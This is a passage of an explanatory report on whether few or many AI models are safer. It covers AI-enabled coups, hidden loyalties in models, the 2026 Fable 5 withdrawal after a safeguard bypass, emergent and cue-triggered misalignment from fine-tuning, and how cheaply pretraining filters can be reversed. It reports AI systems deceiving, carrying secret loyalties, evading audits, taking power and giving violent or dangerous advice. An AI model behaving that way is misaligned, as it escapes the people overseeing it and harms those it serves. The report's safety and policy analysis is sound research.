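Monoculture could also make AI worse at discovery. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent model. A diverse group explores more possibilities and is slower to settle on a promising but wrong idea. It can also include cautious members who check the evidence and bold members who pursue ideas that are unlikely to work. For decades, for example, most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers while a few researchers kept working on the correct explanation, a bacterial infection.

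Part of their case rests on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The theorem concerns problem-solvers who each improve a solution until they get stuck, then pass it to another. Under certain conditions, a diverse group can be expected to beat a group of the best individuals.

Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, A to D, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100.

| Starting point | Expert finishes at | Novice finishes at | Expert and novice together |
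|---|---|---|---|
| A (40) | C (80) | A (40) | D (100) |
| B (60) | C (80) | B (60) | D (100) |
| C (80) | C (80) | D (100) | D (100) |
| D (100) | D (100) | D (100) | D (100) |
| Average | 85 | 75 | 100 |

A second expert with the same method would add nothing, because both get stuck at C. The weaker novice is more useful, since the novice can get from C to D.

However, the theorem's result comes mostly from its assumptions. It assumes that somebody in the pool can improve any solution that isn't the best, so a large enough random group never stays stuck. It also draws the experts from such a large pool that the best ones are practically copies of each other. If the novice in the example couldn't get from C to D, diversity wouldn't help. The group would also have no advantage on an easier problem that the expert could always solve alone.

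The theorem also assumes that everybody recognises a better solution when they see it, which is often false. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Diverse groups should do much better in mathematics or programming, where a proof checker or a test can pick out a single correct attempt.

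Singer and Garzino Demo accept that some kinds of variety are too shallow. A model's criticism of its own work, for example, will usually have the same gaps as the work. They think different personas can help, but that the deepest variety comes from different training data and architectures. This is a good argument for building unusual models, but a weaker one for combining today's leading models, whose mistakes are the most alike.

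### Does competition encourage variety?

In markets that reward novelty, competition pushes people towards different models and different outputs. But Raghavan proves that it doesn't push them far enough.

In one of his examples, two producers each choose between two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2 to customers. If both make the same kind, they split its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the more valuable kind. When the two compete, each settles on making it 80% of the time, but customers would be best off if each made it 60% of the time.

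| How often each makes the more valuable kind | Expected value to customers |
|---|---|
| 100% (ignoring each other) | 3.0 |
| 80% (result of competition) | 3.6 |
| 60% (best for customers) | 3.8 |

The producers choose the more valuable kind too often because each one earns partly by taking from its rival, which adds nothing for customers. In Raghavan's model, the best outcome is worth at most twice the competitive one.

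Competition can also keep a weaker model in use. In the Scattergories experiment, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But Phi-3.5 had a wider range of good answers, so when there were enough players, most of them did better by choosing it. A benchmark that tests each model alone would not measure this advantage.

This pressure applies much more to writers and designers than to hospitals. A hospital gains nothing by making different mistakes from other hospitals, so it has no reason to pay for a less accurate model just because its errors differ. Even competition for customers can reduce variety, as in Wei and colleagues' example of two platforms that both switched to a new all-round model. If variety matters for safety, regulators or large buyers may have to require it.

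### Finding a fault once and fixing it everywhere

A large advantage of a shared model is that its provider can fix a fault for every customer at once. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing a fault in its AI system and reporting it. If they all use one hosted model, the chance that at least one reports the fault on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so the provider will probably hear about it within two days. If each organisation has its own model with its own fault, each fault will go unreported for about 1,000 days on average.

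A provider with a billion users can afford far more testing than a small developer, so a shared model may have fewer faults to begin with. The provider can also fix a fault for every user at once, much as aircraft makers investigate one crash and then change every plane of that type.

The advantage depends on people noticing the fault before it does lasting damage. Two days of wrong tax advice from a chatbot is a nuisance, but two days could be far too long if a shared fault lets attackers into every bank. People may never notice some faults, such as a slight bias against certain job applicants, and these are harder to spot without a different model for comparison. Updates can also introduce new faults, which reach everyone as quickly as fixes do.

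Thousands of variants of a few open-weight models could have the drawbacks of both a few dominant models and many personalised ones. They would inherit many of the same faults from their base models, and nobody could repair all the copies at once.

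## Who decides how a few dominant models behave?

A company that can repair a shared model for a billion people overnight can change the model's behaviour for all of them just as quickly. This danger is separate from technical failure. If the wrong person is in charge of a dominant model, making it more obedient doesn't help, because even a perfectly obedient model would carry out that person's harmful instructions.

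Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the extreme case in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. They argue that the danger exists whether or not developers solve the alignment problem. If developers can give an AI any goal they like, they can make it serve one person. If they fail to align it, a plotter would be deterred only if the misalignment were obvious. If nobody noticed it, a coup leader might win with the help of AI systems that later take power for themselves.

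### Taking power without supporters

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and some of those people may refuse an order. In 1973 President Nixon told the Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Its two most senior officials left rather than do it. The next in line complied, but the departures were public. An AI workforce might carry out an order like that without anybody hearing about it.

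Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter needs 100 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If AI systems that always obey replace 95 of the officers, the plotter needs only five people, and the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real officers don't decide independently, because plotters choose their allies and people tend to join whoever looks likely to win. The 0.003% figure is therefore far too low, but each officer AI replaces still means one fewer person who might refuse.

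Davidson and colleagues describe three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army might rush to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. An AI workforce could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until the company sold the army a system with that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

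By 2030, the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. Davidson and colleagues expect it to have computing power of about 10²³ operations a second by then, and estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If its AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each able to work nearly five times as many hours a year as a person. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the low estimate equals a quarter of that workforce. The more dramatic conclusions therefore depend on the middle or top of a very wide range.

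This argument is about what AI could make possible, and it includes no estimate of how many leaders would try. Loyal AI soldiers are some way off, but exclusive access is closer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small number of approved organisations could use it when it came out in June 2026. Anthropic had good reasons for restricting it, since a wider release would have given criminals the same skills.

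### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and wider sharing of information and access.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Train government and military AI to follow the law, and split command of it among several people | Authorities may disagree about what the law requires, especially in a crisis |
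| Secret loyalty | Independent audits of the weights, training data and code, with separate teams for each stage of training | The lab's AI may be better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding it |
| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with staff, auditors and legislators from every major party, and keep logs of who uses them | Wider access to dangerous skills makes misuse more likely |

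In an auditing experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. Checking a dominant model from the outside, as customers do, is therefore unlikely to be enough to find a hidden objective.

They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier couldn't carry out a coup. This safeguard fails if the suppliers all build on the same lab's base model, because a hidden loyalty might survive fine-tuning and turn up in every product. Even using base models from different labs might not be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening.

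A leader who is already powerful could cancel many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think some, such as terms of service enforced by software, would be hard for one person to remove. Requiring 20 people to approve a major order would reduce the plotter's chances in the example from 59% to 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

### The case for many powerful AIs

Some people would rather prevent a small group from having so much control. They argue that societies with many centres of power have been freer and more resilient, while some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century came from giving one person, party or government too much power. New technologies from the printing press to the mobile phone have caused accidents and crimes, but most have improved people's lives. On this view, anyone who wants to put one AI in charge of everybody's safety has to show, with more than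 thought experiments, that AI is different.

Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, describes further risks of having a single organisation in control. It might lock in its own values permanently. Large institutions also tend to stagnate, and the chance to run this one would attract ruthless people. Its staff might miss an AI's deception that a larger and more varied group of testers would catch. Rival states with nuclear weapons might attack before it finished taking over, so even a failed attempt could be dangerous.

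Duettmann concedes that a world with many powerful AIs has serious risks. More people could get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, any one system could try to take over, and everyone could get stuck in a race that nobody wants. She proposes building protections that don't need a central authority. One example is seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each program only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. Engineers have proved mathematically that this isolation works, and it held up when the American military research agency DARPA had hackers attack vehicles that used it. Duettmann's employer, the Foresight Institute, funds such work.

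These arguments are strongest against a singleton and weaker against the situation in 2026, when several companies compete and any of them could lose its lead. The historical record is also mixed. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if every city had nuclear weapons, and governments have worked for decades to keep the number of nuclear states small. Whether many AIs are safer than a few depends on whether AI is more like printing or nuclear weapons, and it may be like printing for most tasks and like nuclear weapons for a few. The fear of runaway AI has also rested on more than thought experiments since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

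### The case for a few careful developers

Governments can inspect a few developers more easily than many. If a thorough inspection takes 20 specialists, a government with 100 can inspect only five labs at once. A small group of developers can also agree on common limits more easily, and each can watch the others.

Having more projects also raises the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. Suppose each project has a 2% chance per year of releasing a system that does so, and the risks are independent. With three projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With thirty, it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. This calculation applies only to harm that one project can do alone and that nobody else can stop. If the other 29 could contain the damage, having more of them might help.

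Large developers can also afford testing more easily. A $100 million testing programme takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but all of it at a company that brings in $100 million. A developer that is well ahead of its competitors also has time to stop and test. With a four-month lead, it can delay a release by three months and still be first, which it probably couldn't do with a lead of one week.

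All of this is possible with a few developers, but it may not happen. A company with a lead may prefer to use it to increase profits, and a government that can inspect five labs may choose not to. The argument holds only if someone makes the developers use their advantages well, which leaves the question of who that should be.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two cases most directly, by considering what would change if one project replaced the competing Western ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Some Americans have called for a version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AGI.

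The clearest benefit of pooling the West's chips is less racing between Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies look for faults in each other's models. Pooling might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time for caution, or it might frighten China into pooling its own chips.

A single project could also be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and if it were very large it might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller projects. A government might be able to protect a handful of projects nearly as well as one. Security would then be a reason to have five projects instead of fifty, but only a weak reason to go from five to one.

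The greatest weakness of a single project seems to be the power it would concentrate. It would have no rival with the skill to expose a hidden loyalty in its models and no competitor that forced it to sell its best ones, and it would probably work very closely with the president. Its designers could build in checks and let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell them. But the project could abandon these arrangements once it was powerful enough, because they would exist only as a matter of policy, whereas a company can't simply decide to stop having competitors.

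Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain. Two of the three people who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* also worked on Forethought's note, so neither publication is independent support for the other. A single bureaucratic project might develop AI much more slowly, which could reverse the conclusion for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought also explored a project run jointly by several governments, which could reduce one country's control but would still leave a single developer.

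### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the United States government showed how quickly it could act against a dominant provider. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. On June 12, the government ordered the company not to let any foreign national use either of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

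The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. Nearly all the technical details come from Anthropic, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't published the order. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the order was justified.

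The government also influenced the next big release, GPT-5.6. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI, under pressure, first offered the model only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials choosing which companies could use new models, a decision previously made by the labs. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't give approvals for releases.

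An executive order of June 2 set up an officially voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. A legal analysis at Just Security argues that the president couldn't have made it compulsory without a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. The government reportedly finished the framework in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but didn't publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based".

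The withdrawal is encouraging for people who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. One letter to Anthropic cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model within hours, which was possible only because the company had not published the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that this control ends once a developer publishes them.

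The speed alarms people who worry about concentrated power, because the government could use the same method against a company it simply disliked. The proposals by Davidson and colleagues support only part of what the government did. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving hacking skills first to people who protect critical systems, which is roughly what a limited release does. But they also want several independent bodies to oversee such decisions and as much openness as security allows, and in June the executive branch acted alone and in secret.

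Customers depended less on the models than "hundreds of millions of people" suggests, because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models kept working. A business that had built its software around Fable would have had a harder time, since swapping models often takes weeks of engineering. Foreign customers had the most reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them and they can't vote in American elections. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an expert said it would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. The same order would have done far more damage if nearly everyone had relied on one model with no close substitute.

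### European supervision

The European Union regulates the large providers more formally, through its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

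The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of models that might cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Supervision is practical largely because so few companies train such models. Regulators could not supervise every fine-tuned variant in the same way.

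Unlike the June order, these powers come from a published law, providers have a right to respond, and the EU's highest court can review the fines. These safeguards probably make the process slower, which could matter if a model were doing serious damage. Europe's influence also depends on companies wanting access to its customers. A company could keep its best model out of Europe and still use it elsewhere. The Commission also couldn't do much about a coup in Washington. But European supervision gives American labs a second overseer that the American president doesn't control. A world with few developers can still have several regulators, which gives it some of the protection that advocates of a plural world want.

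### Amodei's plan and its critics

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass a law as well. In September he called for AI companies to slow down, arguing that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he set out principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Under these, frontier labs would have to assess their risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. After building a much stronger model, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one.

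Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, usually by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. By contrast, Karpf (2026), who had responded earlier to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous and wanted regulation. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning.

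The charge of regulatory capture is plausible even if Amodei is sincere. Rules with fixed costs hurt small companies most, and if every lab has to wait the same 90 days after each big advance, the leader is likely to stay in front. But the plan is for frontier labs, so it might barely affect a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model. The waiting period would also reduce the leader's advantage if rivals abroad ignored it. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured, a rival that kept working could raise its models' time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. The leader could still make some progress during the wait, since its staff could keep working with the older model.

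The law could restrain the companies or let them capture the regulator, depending on details such as who appoints and pays the evaluators. Voluntary cooperation already has this problem. To get Fable back into use and avoid another dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to its models, along with staff and computing power to help officials test them. That should improve the tests, but it also makes the government rely on the company it is supposed to judge. Amodei seems aware of the wider danger. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the main risks of AI, after authoritarian governments.

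The episode gives mixed support to the idea that a few developers can coordinate. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September proposal within days. Such quick agreement would be hard to imagine among five hundred labs. But agreeing with an essay is much easier than slowing down, and three executives who can coordinate on caution could also coordinate for their own benefit alone.

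### How much can the public change?

Besides governments and companies, the public could help decide how dominant models behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, each describing how the company's models should behave. Anyone can read these rules and object to them, which makes it harder for a company to slant its model in secret. Both companies have also asked members of the public what the rules should be.

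In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public's version. This model was about as capable as one trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products, but it later added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution.

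OpenAI ran a larger exercise in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers on sensitive subjects and compared their views with the Model Spec. Their views mostly matched the spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed or clarified some passages, but it decided for itself which suggestions to accept.

So far, public input has changed details but not the main rules. That may be partly because people broadly like the rules, as OpenAI found. But a thousand people are a tiny sample of a billion users, and neither company has given them a veto. The published rules also don't guarantee how a model behaves, which is why Davidson and colleagues want labs to report how well their models follow them. They would accept a redacted public version for military and research systems, as long as several independent bodies could read the full rules.

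## What goes wrong when thousands of organisations deploy their own models?

The US government could cut off Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic ran every copy. If thousands of hospitals, banks and schools each run a model they have changed, nobody can switch off all the models, and a dangerous one may go unnoticed for a long time. But the amount of harm depends on how far a failure's effects spread and how careful each deployer is, so more deployers won't necessarily mean more harm.

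### Counting failures

Suppose a billion people use AI, *N* deployers serve equal shares of them, and each deployer has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. The last column shows the result if small deployers are ten times as likely to fail.

| | 5 deployers | 1,000 deployers | 1,000 less careful deployers |
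|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure, each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of at least one failure | 0.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Expected number of people harmed, if a failure harms only the deployer's own users | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Expected number of people harmed, if one failure harms everyone | 5 million | 632 million | nearly 1 billion |

When a failure harms only the deployer's own users, the expected harm is the same with five deployers as with a thousand, because the thousand have 200 times as many failures but each harms a 200th as many people. Suppose a billion users are split evenly among the deployers, and each deployer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. A thousand deployers would have about one failure a year, each harming a million people. With only five, nearly every year would pass without a failure, but about once in two centuries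 one would harm 200 million people. Anyone who fears huge disasters more than a steady run of smaller ones should prefer the thousand.

Having a thousand deployers is far worse if one failure can harm everyone. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice hurts its own users, but an agent that helps someone make a biological weapon, or breaks into other companies' computers, can hurt people who have never used it. The 63% figure holds only if deployers fail independently, but variants of one base model often fail together.

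### Why faults last longer

There is little direct evidence on how careful small deployers are, but testing is harder for them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models, and 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing them. There are also far more variants than outside testers can handle. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public models that developers had labelled as descendants of four small base models, and evaluated 14 models.

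When a tester does find a fault in an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the faulty copies would stay on other people's machines.

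Repairs therefore depend on each deployer. If half of the deployers still using a faulty version replaced it each month, about 16 out of 1,000 would still be using it after six months. Anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the training. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch for already fine-tuned models that would avoid this retraining, but deployers would still have to know about the patch and install it.

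Deployers may also not recognise a fault because each sees so little of it. If a fault causes one strange incident a year at each of 1,000 organisations, each may put its incident down to chance. Nobody has a complete record of how people use an open-weight model, so these incidents are hard to add up.

It can also be unclear who is responsible when a model causes harm. If a clinic's assistant gives fatal advice, the fault could lie with the company that trained the base model, the anonymous developer who fine-tuned it, whoever compressed it, or the cloud company that hosted it. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains like this make it harder to hold anyone accountable and give more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour. The clinic is the easiest to sue, but it is probably the least able to find the cause.

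### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and *DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that well-meaning developers are unlikely to do this by accident.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

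The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance, the figure was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to learn something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people insecure code, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere.

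*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned variant improved the variant's behaviour.

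Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a deployer is less likely to notice subtle errors in a training set.

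### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tried it on 12 open-weight models, training each one twice with different random settings. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned both times, and three more did once. In the test, models completed neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

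A broader test found bigger differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model misbehaved at a rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, its score was

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. A model whose rate of deceptive answers rose from 50% to 71% would score 0.42. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so the content of the training data caused the change.

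The results at both extremes need caveats. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters couldn't modify much of it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. Both results could be right, because the two consistent cases in the first study were models with more than 200 billion weights, and the second study included no models above 70 billion.

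Most of these experiments used training sets full of bad examples, which an honest company would hardly ever collect. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before the training. A company's records are more likely to contain mostly good examples with some bad ones mixed in.

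### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Mixing good and bad examples can hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. In another experiment, 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad examples.

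| Bad examples in the training data | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | The question mentions fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code | Instructions to format the answer as code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |

For example, the recipe model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

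This is a serious problem for organisations that customise models, because their everyday requests usually resemble their training data. A bank that fine-tunes a model on past loan decisions will use it for new ones. If some of the past decisions were dishonest, the model might pass a general safety test and then behave badly on loan requests. The bank could catch this by testing the model on requests in the same format as its own records, but only if it knows that a general test isn't enough.

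Even a general test can give the wrong impression. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

Stopping training early can reduce the danger, as can a little further training on harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of the 40 training steps and was still aligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues trained models that insecure code had misaligned on 200 harmless examples, which eliminated the misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues gave models up to 10,000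 harmless examples after the insecure code, and the models still misbehaved when a request contained a coding cue. Stopping early therefore looks more reliable than repairing a model afterwards, though a company needs good tests to know when to stop.

### Filtering what a base model learns

A developer can try to make a base model safer for everyone by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Every copy then lacks that knowledge, whoever runs it.

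In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on all the data and the others on data from which an automatic filter had removed biology documents that might help someone develop a weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in pre-training, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the other model on questions related to biological weapons, but about as well on other subjects.

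The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to put the knowledge back, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text. People can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened an alternative safeguard. Ordinary deployers are therefore less likely to damage the filtering by accident.

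However, training a model for 10,000 steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50, so someone with the right data and skills could reverse the filter for less than $100. The paper also reports a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses but had little effect on predictions about other proteins. Restoring the largest model, with 3 billion weights, took the most computing power but still cost only about $80.

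Filtering may work better as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found larger effects in larger models, and *DETER* (2026) cites research in which removing individual tokens, rather than whole documents, also became more effective with scale. Nobody has shown that this would make a filter on a frontier model too expensive to reverse.

A filter also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant scientific text, the models answered well. A second safeguard prevented this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, as Casper and colleagues note, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

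For these reasons, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with other defences. Filtering probably helps most against accidents and casual misuse, and much less against a well-prepared group.

Filtering pre-training data doesn't seem to help against emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pre-trained on different data, including one whose data was filtered and one given extra material meant to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Even when a filter has removed facts from the pre-training data, a model can still learn from a few thousand fine-tuning examples that it is supposed to be a bad assistant.

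### Hosted customisation and incident reports

Organisations could also customise models on a provider's machines, as they can with Tinker. The provider can examine the training data, test the finished variant and switch it off if it proves dangerous, unless the customer has downloaded it. The provider can also run checks that a hospital couldn't develop alone. For example, Wang and colleagues propose looking for the toxic-persona pattern as an early warning, because they sometimes detected a misaligned model this way before their behavioural tests did.

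Hosting is safer only if the provider does these checks. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The checks also take away some of the privacy and control that may have led customers to want their own model.

Shared incident reporting would help organisations that run their own copies. In the earlier example, 1,000 deployers each had one strange incident a year. If only a tenth reported it to a common database, the database would receive about two reports a week, probably enough for someone to investigate. Each report would have to name the base model and any later changes so that investigators could tell which other organisations had the same fault.

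Companies have reasons to keep quiet, though, since a report might embarrass them or help someone sue them. A reporting system would therefore need to protect companies that report promptly, or make reporting compulsory. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but most organisations that customise a model don't count as providers.

### When does a customer become a provider in the EU?

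An organisation that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes how general, capable or risky the model is, and the Commission assumes that it does above this threshold.

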